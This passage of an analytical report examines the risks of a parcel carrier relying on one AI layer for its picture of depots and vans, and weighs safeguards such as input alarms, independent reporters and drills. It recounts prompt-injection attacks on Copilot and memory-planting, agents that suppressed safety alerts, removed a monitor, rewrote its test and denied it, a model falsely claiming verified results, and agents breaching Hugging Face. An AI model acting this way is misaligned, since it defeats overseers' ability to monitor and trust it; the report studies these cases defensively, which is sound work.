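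The picture that managers rebuild will also be rougher than the AI layer's. They may know which vans are off the road and which invoice matters but know nothing about next week's fuel, so a long outage causes other losses that the table leaves out.

### Wouldn't a second AI provider solve the problem?

A second provider solves part of the problem. If Anthropic's models are down or a government has barred them, the carrier can send its questions to OpenAI's. For a withdrawal in particular, a spare model the carrier has already tested could reduce months of work to an afternoon.

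But the model is only one of the five components the layer needs. If each component works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, a spare model cuts the layer's downtime from about 44 hours a year to 35. The gain is larger if models fail more often than the other components. If the model works only 99.5% of the time, an equally reliable spare cuts the layer's downtime from 79 hours to 35. In both cases, the other four components account for nearly all the remaining downtime.

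A backup AI service may also fail at the same time as the main one. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) records that on 3 September 2026 the Duke University IT office was telling staff and students about problems with both OpenAI and Claude. A customer who had paid for both could have found neither working properly.

Control Risks, a consultancy that sells advice on such risks, suggests that organizations ask whether they can see what their AI is doing, stop it, undo its actions and replace it. If the carrier had a contract for a second model, it might wrongly conclude that it could replace the first. The new model would have no information about the carrier's vans. It would need the records, the layer's memory, the list of who may read what, and working connections to the workshop and finance. If the first provider hosts any of these, the carrier may lose access to them along with the model.

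Search can cause a delay that is easy to overlook, because the lists of numbers that one company's model makes from the records generally don't work with another's. If the model that makes these lists becomes unavailable, the carrier has to process all its records again. This takes about five and a half hours for ten million passages at 500 a second. During that time, the spare model might be running but unable to search the records.

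A spare copy of the data would help with failures that a spare model can't fix. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. But a copy reproduces any wrong entries in the original, and it can depend on the failed site in ways nobody has noticed. For a while that night, some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, couldn't query their data in any region because part of the identity check went through Virginia.

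Even a complete spare has to take over at the right moment. AWS's system for handling customers' support requests switched to another region as planned. It was also designed to bypass the component that looks up account details if that component failed to respond. But the component responded with invalid information, and customers could not open a support case for nearly three hours. The carrier's spare could fail in the same way if it takes over only when the main layer stops responding, because the main layer could keep giving answers based on yesterday's records.

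## Who could manipulate the layer, and would anyone notice?

A layer that relies on outdated records misleads people by accident. Five parties could also distort what it reports, deliberately or for reasons that seem good to them.

| Party | What it can change at the parcel carrier | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The tickets, counts and messages that the layer reads | A bonus, less blame or quicker help for their depot |
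| Managers who configure the layer | Definitions, thresholds and who sees what | Results that look better to their own superiors |
| Outsiders | Emails, invoices and web pages that the layer reads | A sale, an early payment, stolen data or a stranded fleet |
| The vendor | The model and the rules around it | Revenue, or less legal and political risk |
| The AI system | Its summaries, and any records its agents write | A task that counts as finished, or a user's approval |

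### Staff who write the records

People who know which figures their superiors watch tend to improve those figures, whether or not the work improves. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) documents this in the English health service in the early 2000s. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times to meet the limit. Services could also decide which emergencies were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Hospitals had four hours to deal with each emergency patient, and some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could meet the limit.

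Only the "corrected" times were false entries. The patients in the ambulances had not entered the building, so a system that read every hospital record would have found nothing wrong.

The carrier's staff could do much the same. If the layer flags any van that has been off the road for 24 hours, a depot manager can close the ticket after 23 hours and open a new one. If tickets that mention safety bring a mechanic sooner, staff will soon mention it in most tickets. They may learn these tricks faster than they would with a human boss, because they can ask the layer why another depot's van was given priority.

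Some gaming would become harder, though. When services altered their response times, the recorded times clustered just under eight minutes. A layer could search for such patterns in every depot's figures each night. It could also compare tickets with the vans' mileage, which staff can't easily change. But it can't find a fault that a driver and a manager have agreed not to report.

### Managers who decide what the layer reports

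Someone has to define what the layer counts as a problem. Suppose a regional director tells it to count a van as available once the workshop has booked the repair. Every ticket remains accurate, but the van shortage disappears from the summaries that all twelve depots read. The director may think this definition is sensible.

In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs investigated waiting times at the department's hospital system in Phoenix. The official data showed that a sample of 226 new patients had waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the investigators found that the average was actually 115 days. About 1,700 waiting veterans were not on the official electronic list, so no summary of that list could have included them. Waiting times were a factor in senior managers' awards and pay.

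A doctor who had worked at Phoenix helped expose this. He and his colleagues had met the patients, so they knew something was wrong without needing the official data. Keeping people off a list also takes the cooperation of many clerks, any of whom might talk. But one person can change an AI layer's definition of "available" by writing a single sentence. Others can at least read that sentence easily afterwards if the carrier keeps a history of the layer's instructions and lets someone other than the director see it.

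### Outsiders who write something the layer will read

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart, but a model has only learned from training which parts to follow. If a supplier's document contains a sentence addressed to the AI system, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. An attacker can make the sentence almost invisible, so a manager who opens the document sees nothing odd. The effect may end with one answer, but if the system saves the sentence in its memory, it can go on treating it as a fact or a user's wish long after somebody has deleted the document.

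*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes tests of this kind of manipulation on Microsoft's Copilot. Permiso sent emails with instructions for Copilot hidden among ordinary business text. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot sometimes added a fake security warning with a link, in the same format as the rest of the summary. People have learned to be suspicious of such warnings in emails, but may trust one from an assistant their employer gave them.

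The results depended on where people used Copilot. With Outlook's summary button, Copilot sometimes refused to summarize the email, while Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software, was the most likely to pass on the fake warning. In one test, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their contents into the attacker's link, so clicking it could have sent them outside the company.

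Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished fixing it on 11 March, 47 days after the report. Permiso describes only its own tests, not attacks on real victims, and notes that a company's other security software might have blocked the link.

The best evidence that people already plant false memories comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts to put a lasting recommendation into an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor. A typical attempt used a button offering an AI summary of a web page. Clicking it produced the summary but also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools let any website add such a button.

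Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. How well they worked varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot. Users can also review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize. But those memories normally belong to one user. If the carrier's layer has one memory for everybody, a buyer who clicks a brake supplier's button could move that supplier up the list at all twelve depots without anyone else knowing about the click.

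Other attacks steal information instead of changing it. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral analyse a flaw that let an outsider extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers who found the flaw told Microsoft in January 2025, and the company finished fixing it in May. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more attack methods on 5 December. Theft doesn't distort the carrier's picture of its depots, but a thief who reads the layer's reports can learn what it monitors.

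### How often do these attacks work?

The best models now resist most prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan AI, describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, they had to make an AI agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the answer the user would see. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

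Newer models resist injection attacks better. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 tests of agents that use a web browser. In a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the next version, reports similar or better results on every injection test it covers. These are Anthropic's own figures, and OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never be solved completely.

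A 2% success rate is low for one target but less reassuring against an attacker who keeps trying. Someone with fifty different plans, each as good as those in the test and each allowed 15 attempts, would have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attackers may do worse because they can't always see whether an attempt succeeded. The carrier's defenders may also notice the failures.

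Smaller, cheaper models are much easier to manipulate. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested many of them, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average as judged by another AI model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, 41.9% succeeded. The carrier has to process 5,000 events a day, so it may well use a cheap model to sort them and an expensive one only to write the summary. If the cheap model discards a warning, the expensive one can't include it in the summary.

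An attacker who fails to control the answer may still spoil it. In the same test, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 8.4% of the attacks, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

### Stuxnet showed operators a recording

Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran, is an older case of a falsified display and involved no AI. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

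In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security specialist Ralph Langner analysed the code of the Stuxnet worm. One version first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Operators' screens showed a healthy plant, and the software that should have raised an alarm did not, because both relied on the replayed readings. A later version damaged the centrifuges by changing their speed.

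Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security later estimated that the attack may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. International inspectors noticed that the plant was removing unusually many machines, but they could not see the cause. A small antivirus company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting.

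In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had a screen that had accidentally stopped showing alarms, but several callers contradicted it. At Natanz, the attackers designed the display to look normal, and the operators had no similar callers. Broken centrifuges were weak evidence of an attack because the Iranian machines often broke anyway. Similarly, if the carrier's vans regularly need new brakes, a few more failures than usual won't make anyone suspect the layer.

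Stuxnet took expert knowledge of one plant's equipment and probably years of work by a government. A criminal or an impatient supplier can plant a sentence in an email with far less expertise and effort, but gets much less control over the result. Stuxnet replaced the plant's readings exactly, while a planted sentence changes a model's answer only some of the time, and often in ways the attacker didn't expect.

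### What the vendor can change

The company that supplies the model can alter every customer's layer at once. It can update the model, change the instructions that come with it or give some requests weaker answers, and customers usually see only the result.

Anthropic has announced a restriction of this kind. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*, describes measures that "will not be visible to the user" and that make Claude less effective at helping people build the most advanced AI models. A parcel carrier doesn't build AI models, so it would lose nothing. Anthropic also published the restriction, which a company trying to deceive its customers would be unlikely to do. But the restriction is evidence that a vendor can reduce the quality of answers on one subject without the user being able to tell from the answer.

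Vendors also watch what their customers' agents do. OpenAI tells developers that it monitors for misbehaving agents and can stop some of them. It adds that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep human approval for important actions. At the carrier, a false alarm could stop an agent after it had cancelled one order for brake parts but before it had placed the next. The parts would then go unordered because of a decision made outside the company.

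There seems to be no public case of a vendor slanting a customer's operational reports for profit. A vendor that did so would risk the trust of thousands of customers to gain something from one. Vendors are more likely to distort reports through a change they consider harmless or justified.

### Error, flattery and deliberate misreporting

An AI system can also distort the organization's picture of its own situation when nobody has asked it to. The three ways this can happen look alike in a morning summary but need different responses.

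**Error** is a plain mistake, as when the layer misreads a ticket and counts van 31 as repaired. Such mistakes don't depend on who is asking, but they may still skew in one direction, for example if mechanics close tickets early more often than late.

**Flattery** means slanting an answer towards what the reader wants to hear. A manager who writes "we're fine for Thursday, aren't we?" may get a more cheerful answer than one who asks how many vans will be running. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company thought one cause was extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had tested the update and gone ahead with the release, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This resembles the loop that Mitchell and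 colleagues feared, in which developers train a system on approval and it learns to please. The carrier could test for flattery by asking the same question in a hopeful tone and then a worried one, and comparing the answers.

**Deliberate misreporting** is harder to establish. The system must have information that contradicts its report and give the false report because of what it achieves, such as getting a task accepted. Hyrax (2026) quotes an example from a system card that OpenAI published in June. During internal testing, a model called Sol changed a research document to state that a calculation "had been computed and verified" when no such result existed. OpenAI attributed this kind of behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task. For the carrier, the motive would matter less than where the claim ended up, because the layer reads tickets from its own agents as reports from the workshop.

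Investigators can look for a motive in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

### The agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work inside the company weakened the system that monitors for misbehaving AI (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

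In one case, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build tests from feedback that employees had posted on Slack, and told it not to post any messages there. When the monitoring stalled, the agent first concluded that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent later ordered the alerts suppressed anyway, and the second agent emptied their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person got an alert. The main agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but didn't disclose that the alerts had been suppressed.

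In the other case, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of one software system into another. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra passed the job to a second agent with a looser instruction, to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the code it was copying, and both agents treated this as permission to drop the monitor. They removed it and replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that passed only if the monitor was absent. Astra then reported that the work was done. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

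OpenAI didn't rate either case at its highest severity level, and its systems didn't automatically stop either run. It had also seen several other cases in which agents launched new programs with monitoring turned off. It has since told the AI reviewer that checks its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any workload that lacks adequate monitoring.

OpenAI says "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." The agents may not have understood why the monitoring mattered, or they may have tended to avoid that kind of monitoring in particular. OpenAI plans to test these explanations by giving agents matched pairs of tasks, rerunning agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examining activity inside the models.

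So Astra's denial was false, but the evidence doesn't show that it was a lie. The disclosure is strong evidence that an agent can remove a safeguard while doing an ordinary job, rewrite the test that would have revealed the removal, and then answer a direct question about it wrongly. The user could discover the truth because the code was still there to inspect. A depot manager who asks the layer whether it left anything out of the summary may have nothing similar to inspect.

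### Why a sole holder attracts manipulation

Manipulating a layer pays better when more people depend on it. Suppose a supplier would gain £300 from each depot manager it misled, and a convincing deception costs £1,000 to prepare. The supplier would lose money by deceiving one manager, but deceiving the layer would mislead all twelve and bring in £3,600. The carrier could therefore face attempts that nobody would have bothered to make when it still had its morning call.

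A false claim is also more likely to go unnoticed. On the call, both the mechanic and finance could check a supplier's story. If each had an even chance of spotting a falsehood from their own knowledge, they would have caught three quarters of false stories between them. Once both get their information from the layer, they are likely to repeat the story to each other. This is the common-cause problem again, but now a person chooses the error and can pick one that the readers cannot check.

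If finance finds that somebody has planted a false entry about one supplier, managers can't know which other lines of the report are also false. They may have to work without the layer until someone has examined it. An intruder who wanted to stop the carrier's vans might therefore only need managers to discover the false entry at four in the morning.

### Are human managers any more honest?

The best reply to these concerns is that people distort reports too, and that a central layer is easier to inspect than hundreds of managers who each distort their own. Research on human reporting supports the first claim. *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (Read, 1962) compared 52 managers with their superiors and found that the more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurately he tended to report problems upward. Managers distorted more when they trusted their superiors less.

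Having many reporters doesn't help if they all have the same reason to mislead. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, found that US Army officers routinely certified that they had met requirements when they had not. Earlier research had counted 297 days of compulsory training but only 256 days available for it, so full compliance was impossible. A commander who reported honestly would have looked worse than everyone else. As a result, senior officers received many separate reports that agreed but were wrong.

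Investigators can check a layer for manipulation in ways they can't check a manager whom a supplier may have influenced. They can run the layer again without a suspicious document to see whether its answer changes, or give it a known problem to see whether it reports the problem. Microsoft's security team has published searches that a company can use to find every email containing a link that tries to plant a memory in an AI assistant.

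Investigators have already used such records on a large scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in July. The agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. They could hardly have studied several hundred human conspirators in the same way if those people had only talked.

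But somebody has to decide to look. According to The Next Web, Anthropic audited 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI's first incident became public. The Next Web also reports that manual audits and outside researchers uncovered the two companies' agent breakouts, "not once by automated detection". That may understate what the automatic tools detected, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of them had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. OpenAI failed to act on that and other warnings.

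Logs do little to protect against staff who game the figures, because the false information enters before the logging begins. Logs are also only as trustworthy as the people and agents who can change them. In the Astra case, the agents altered the test that should have shown whether the monitor was there.

Even if a layer distorts much less than people do, each distortion may do more damage. Suppose each of the carrier's twelve depot managers independently hides a serious problem on 10% of days. An average of 1.2 depots misreport each day, but all twelve will practically never do so at once. Now suppose manipulation affects the layer on only 1% of days, but distorts its report on every depot when it does. The average falls to 0.12 depots a day, but the carrier is wrong about all twelve on two or three of the year's 250 working days.

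Which is worse depends on whether the depots can help one another. If one depot has secretly run short of vans, the other eleven can lend it some once the shortage is discovered, but if all twelve are short, none has vans to lend. For problems that stay within one depot, such as a padded fuel bill, the carrier would be better off with the layer. The layer also compares more favorably if the managers share a bonus scheme, because they may then all hide the same shortage in the same week.

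## Which safeguards keep a second picture alive, and what do they cost?

If one false report can mislead all twelve depots, the carrier needs a second way to track its vans, one that the same fault or intruder can't affect. The possible safeguards protect against different failures, and their cost ranges from almost nothing to the wages of extra staff.

### Watching what goes into the layer

The cheapest safeguard is an alarm for when one of the layer's inputs stops or goes stale. A small program on a separate computer records when each connector last delivered something and warns a person if the gap is too long. The limit might be an hour for workshop tickets and 26 hours for a ledger that sends one file a night. Some sources, such as suppliers' emails, often send nothing for long periods for good reasons, so for these the program can send a harmless test message every hour and check that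 it reaches the layer.

In 2003, FirstEnergy had no monitor to tell it when its alarm software failed. NERC has since required grid operators to have one. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) also advises utilities to look for gaps in their alarms and add further fail-safes. This advice is based on reported failures, not on a comparison of utilities with and without such monitors.

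The main drawback is the demand on people's attention. If the carrier checks twenty connectors every hour and one check in a hundred gives a false alarm, staff will get about five false alarms a day and soon start ignoring them. The warning also has to reach the managers who use the layer, since FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to its computer staff. The layer's agents must not be able to change who receives the warning, because OpenAI's agents silenced safety alerts by changing who received them. An input alarm also cannot detect a false ticket that arrives on time.

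### Getting back to the original records

To check the layer's claims, managers need direct access to the workshop tickets, invoices and sensor readings. Fifteen logins at, say, £30 a month each would cost £5,400 a year. Managers also have to use the logins often enough to remember how.

Access alone may not be enough. Birmingham City Council had its bank statements but no practical way to compare them with its books. The carrier should therefore keep a few simple searches that run without the layer, such as searches for vans off the road and unpaid invoices. These won't help if drivers report faults only to the layer, or if the layer's agents write the tickets. The workshop software should show whether a person, an instrument or an agent made each entry, and the carrier should keep a daily copy that agents can't alter.

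Summaries that link each claim to its source make checking faster. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passage and its timestamp, separating evidence from inference, and giving no answer when the records are weak or contradictory. They warn that citing a document can make a claim look credible even when the document doesn't support it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), people checked four AI search engines and found that about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are long out of date, but readers still have to open the link to see whether a source supports the claim.

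If twelve managers each checked every line of a twenty-line summary, at a minute per line, they would spend a combined four hours a day, almost as much as the old morning call took. Checking three random lines each would take 36 minutes in total, but neither method would reveal what the summary left out.

### A channel with its own staff

An independent channel can reveal the layer's omissions because its information comes directly from the yard. The carrier could employ somebody to visit and phone the depots and report what they learn before seeing the layer's summary. In the earlier example, out of every hundred problems, such a reporter caught four that the layer had missed. If the carrier has a hundred serious problems a year and the job costs £40,000 a year, each extra catch costs £10,000. That is a low price for preventing a stranded fleet but a high one for preventing one late pallet.

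The channel is useless if nobody acts on its reports. FirstEnergy's operators discounted accurate phone calls because their screens showed nothing wrong. The carrier therefore needs a rule that somebody goes to look whenever the reporter contradicts the layer, regardless of which one they believe.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an AI system should not benefit from approving its output. At the carrier, the reporter shouldn't work for a director whose bonus depends on how many vans are available. The channel could also fail without anyone noticing. If the reporter starts reading the layer's summary first to save time, the two accounts will agree more often, and managers may take this as a sign that both are accurate.

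### What a second model adds

A second AI model from another maker would cost less than a reporter. It could read the same records and write its own summary, and a program could flag differences between the two summaries. This should catch some misread tickets and omissions. It may also catch planted instructions, since an instruction that works on one model may not work on another.

But separately built systems often fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed the same test far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60%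 of the time. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but comparing two models' answers still can't reveal a mistake they share.

The carrier would learn more by giving the second model different information. That model could estimate the number of vans on the road from fuel receipts and sensor data instead of tickets. If it estimates 120 and the layer reports 140, somebody should count the vans. But a second model, like a spare provider, doesn't help managers work without AI.

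### Practising without the layer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Otherwise an organization may end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it. NERC similarly advises utilities to cover the loss of the energy management system in their recovery plans, and to have staff practise those plans under realistic conditions. According to NERC's 2021 analysis, some responses in 2020 were slow because utilities hadn't planned properly for remote work and for split shifts at backup control centres.

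*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. This suggests that the carrier's managers should use drills to practise working out why vans are missing, rather than filling in paper forms. The study didn't test whether drills keep these skills from declining.

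A drill can cause harm if managers miss a real problem while the layer is off for them, so one person should keep watching the layer and step in if necessary. If managers know the date in advance, they can read the summary just beforehand or bring in a veteran, and the drill will then measure how they do when prepared.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Mitchell and colleagues drew most of their measures for designers and employers from earlier research and proposed two themselves. They didn't test any of the measures, but other researchers have tested some of the ideas behind them.

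One idea is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to change meals using AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, so managers may push to have such features removed.

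Planted errors show whether reviewers are paying attention. Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans partly for this reason. The carrier could plant one harmless error a week, such as a van listed at the wrong depot, and correct it before anybody acts on it. If managers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 67% and 89%. However, staff might start to dismiss real errors as tests.

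| Measure | Example at the carrier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | A manager writes down a van count before opening the summary | Reduced overreliance in an experiment with individuals |
| Planted errors | Someone lists a van at the wrong depot | Related research on visual search; airports use the method |
| Fewer, grouped approvals | A manager reviews thirty part orders together | Indirect: clinicians accept fewer reminders as the number grows |
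| Breaks and rotation | A manager reviews another depot's report every third month | Breaks help people on monotonous watches; little evidence on rotating people who review AI |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when more is at stake | A log shows that a manager approves large orders without opening the invoices | None; a new proposal |
| Tracking whether the AI's style changes as reviewers tire | Summaries grow shorter and more confident late in a shift | None; a new proposal |

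Rotating reviewers brings a fresh perspective but loses local knowledge. A manager from another depot won't know that one workshop always closes its tickets early. Rotation also does little to catch problems that reviewers all miss because they read the same report.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use data from monitoring reviewers to judge their performance. Reviewers might then improve their figures instead of their reviews, for example by leaving a page open for ten minutes. The researchers expect breaks, rotation and planted errors to keep working when a reviewer is tired, because these measures don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at that moment.

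### A minimal programme for the parcel carrier

The carrier could start with one telephone report a week and two rebuilding exercises a year.

Each week, a coordinator picks a depot. Its manager walks around the yard, talks to the workshop and notes which vans are missing and why, without opening the layer. The coordinator then phones the manager and first asks what is worrying them, because a fixed list of questions would miss anything its designers hadn't thought of. The coordinator compares the manager's report with the layer's, and if they differ, somebody checks the van or the invoice.

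Twice a year, managers lose access to the layer without warning and have to work out which deliveries are at risk. The coordinator records how long this takes them.

| Activity | Staff hours each time | Times a year | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager inspects the yard and takes notes | 0.75 | 52 | 39 |
| Two people talk for fifteen minutes | 0.5 | 52 | 26 |
| The coordinator compares the two reports | 0.5 | 52 | 26 |
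| Somebody checks the differences | 0.25 | 52 | 13 |
| Fifteen people rebuild the picture for six hours | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| The coordinator prepares and marks the exercise | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **304** |

The old morning call took 1,250 hours over 250 working days, so the programme takes about a quarter as much time. If practice cut reconstruction time to 90 minutes, the programme's total would fall to 169 hours.

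Suppose each telephone report covers twenty facts, the layer is wrong about one fact in 200, and managers are wrong about one in twenty. Over a year the coordinator would find roughly five mistakes by the layer and 52 by managers, or about one difference a week. Most checks would show that the layer was right, so the carrier should judge the programme by the few layer mistakes it catches.

The weekly call can't catch every failure in time. If the layer goes wrong on Tuesday, the vans may run out before the next call on Monday, so the input alarm has to cover some of these faster failures. An error at a single depot could also last for months. With a fixed rota, the coordinator would reach every depot within twelve weeks, but each manager could tidy up beforehand. If the coordinator picked a depot at random each week, any given depot would have a 35% chance of going twelve weeks without a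 call.

The exercises matter only if the carrier acts on the results. If managers need six hours to rebuild the picture and the fleet will be stranded in two, the carrier can train people or keep better lists so they can do it faster. It can also stock spare vans and brake parts, which would give managers more time.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no law covered here requires an ordinary company to be able to rebuild its AI layer's picture without the layer.

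The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing oversight. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so Article 14 won't apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products.

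The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes AI that dispatches emergency services and AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply. A modern version of London's 1992 ambulance system would probably be covered if it used AI. Most company software isn't on the list. The European Commission's guidance on employment gives two examples close to the carrier's case. The high-risk category for managing workers covers a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality and ratings and gives the best shifts to the highest ranked. It doesn't cover a courier's system that tracks parcels and alerts only the employee in charge, which is the closer match to the carrier's layer.

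The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 doesn't require an independent channel. According to the European Commission, the article requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, with some exceptions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance. The carrier's vendor, for example, has no control over whether managers keep their morning call. Technical standards might eventually add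 detail, but the European Parliament reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which was adopted in 2022 and has applied since January 2025, sets stricter duties for banks and other financial firms. They must have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions, allow for the supplier's failure in those strategies, and test their exit plans. A bank could meet this duty by moving its layer to another supplier, even if it never showed that its staff could manage without a layer.

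The rules for North American grid operators come closest to limiting reconstruction time. NERC's *EOP-008-2*, which the US energy regulator FERC has approved, covers the loss of a control centre. The backup must give operators situational awareness and be fully working within two hours. Like the previous version, *Standard EOP-008-1*, it requires that the main and backup functions not depend on each other, and that operators run the backup for at least two continuous hours in a yearly test. But the backup also relies on software, so operators can pass the test without working from telephone calls and paper.

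NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, requires many medium-sized and large courier companies to plan for business continuity, but it doesn't set a time limit for reconstructing an AI layer. Companies can also choose to follow ISO 22301, an international business continuity standard that includes regular exercises.

### Could extra checks make the carrier less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. Backups can share a fault or introduce a new one. In 1966, for example, a metal plate added to a reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel. People may also work less carefully if they think somebody else is checking, and an organization that feels safer may take more risks.

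At the carrier, for example, an extra copy of the records would give thieves another target, and a director who hears about the weekly calls may decide to sell the spare vans. Managers may also read the layer's summary less carefully because the coordinator is checking it. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 5% of problems. Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated do better only if each misses less than about 22%. If both relax until they each miss 25%, together they will miss 6.25%, and the carrier will be paying for a second reviewer while missing more problems than it did with one.

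Sagan argues from cases and reasoning, so he doesn't show how often redundancy backfires. But his argument does give the carrier reasons to make one named person responsible for each check, to plant errors to find out whether anyone is slacking, and to keep its spare vans.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

A person's picture may be worse than the layer's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI alone and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. Current models beat people at more tasks, so the objection has probably become stronger.

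It is a good reason not to let managers overrule the layer whenever they disagree with it. But improving everyday decisions is a different purpose from detecting or surviving a failure. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish handover and error detection from synergy, where a person and an AI system together outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison tests synergy.

In the earlier example, the manager judges 95% of vans correctly and the layer judges 99.5% correctly. The two would disagree about roughly 55 vans in 1,000. If a mechanic inspected those vans and always judged them correctly, the carrier would make an average of one mistake in every 4,000 vans, compared with one in 200 if it always followed the layer. The manager would help despite being less accurate, because the carrier would respond to each disagreement by inspecting the van instead of treating the manager's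 judgment as a vote.

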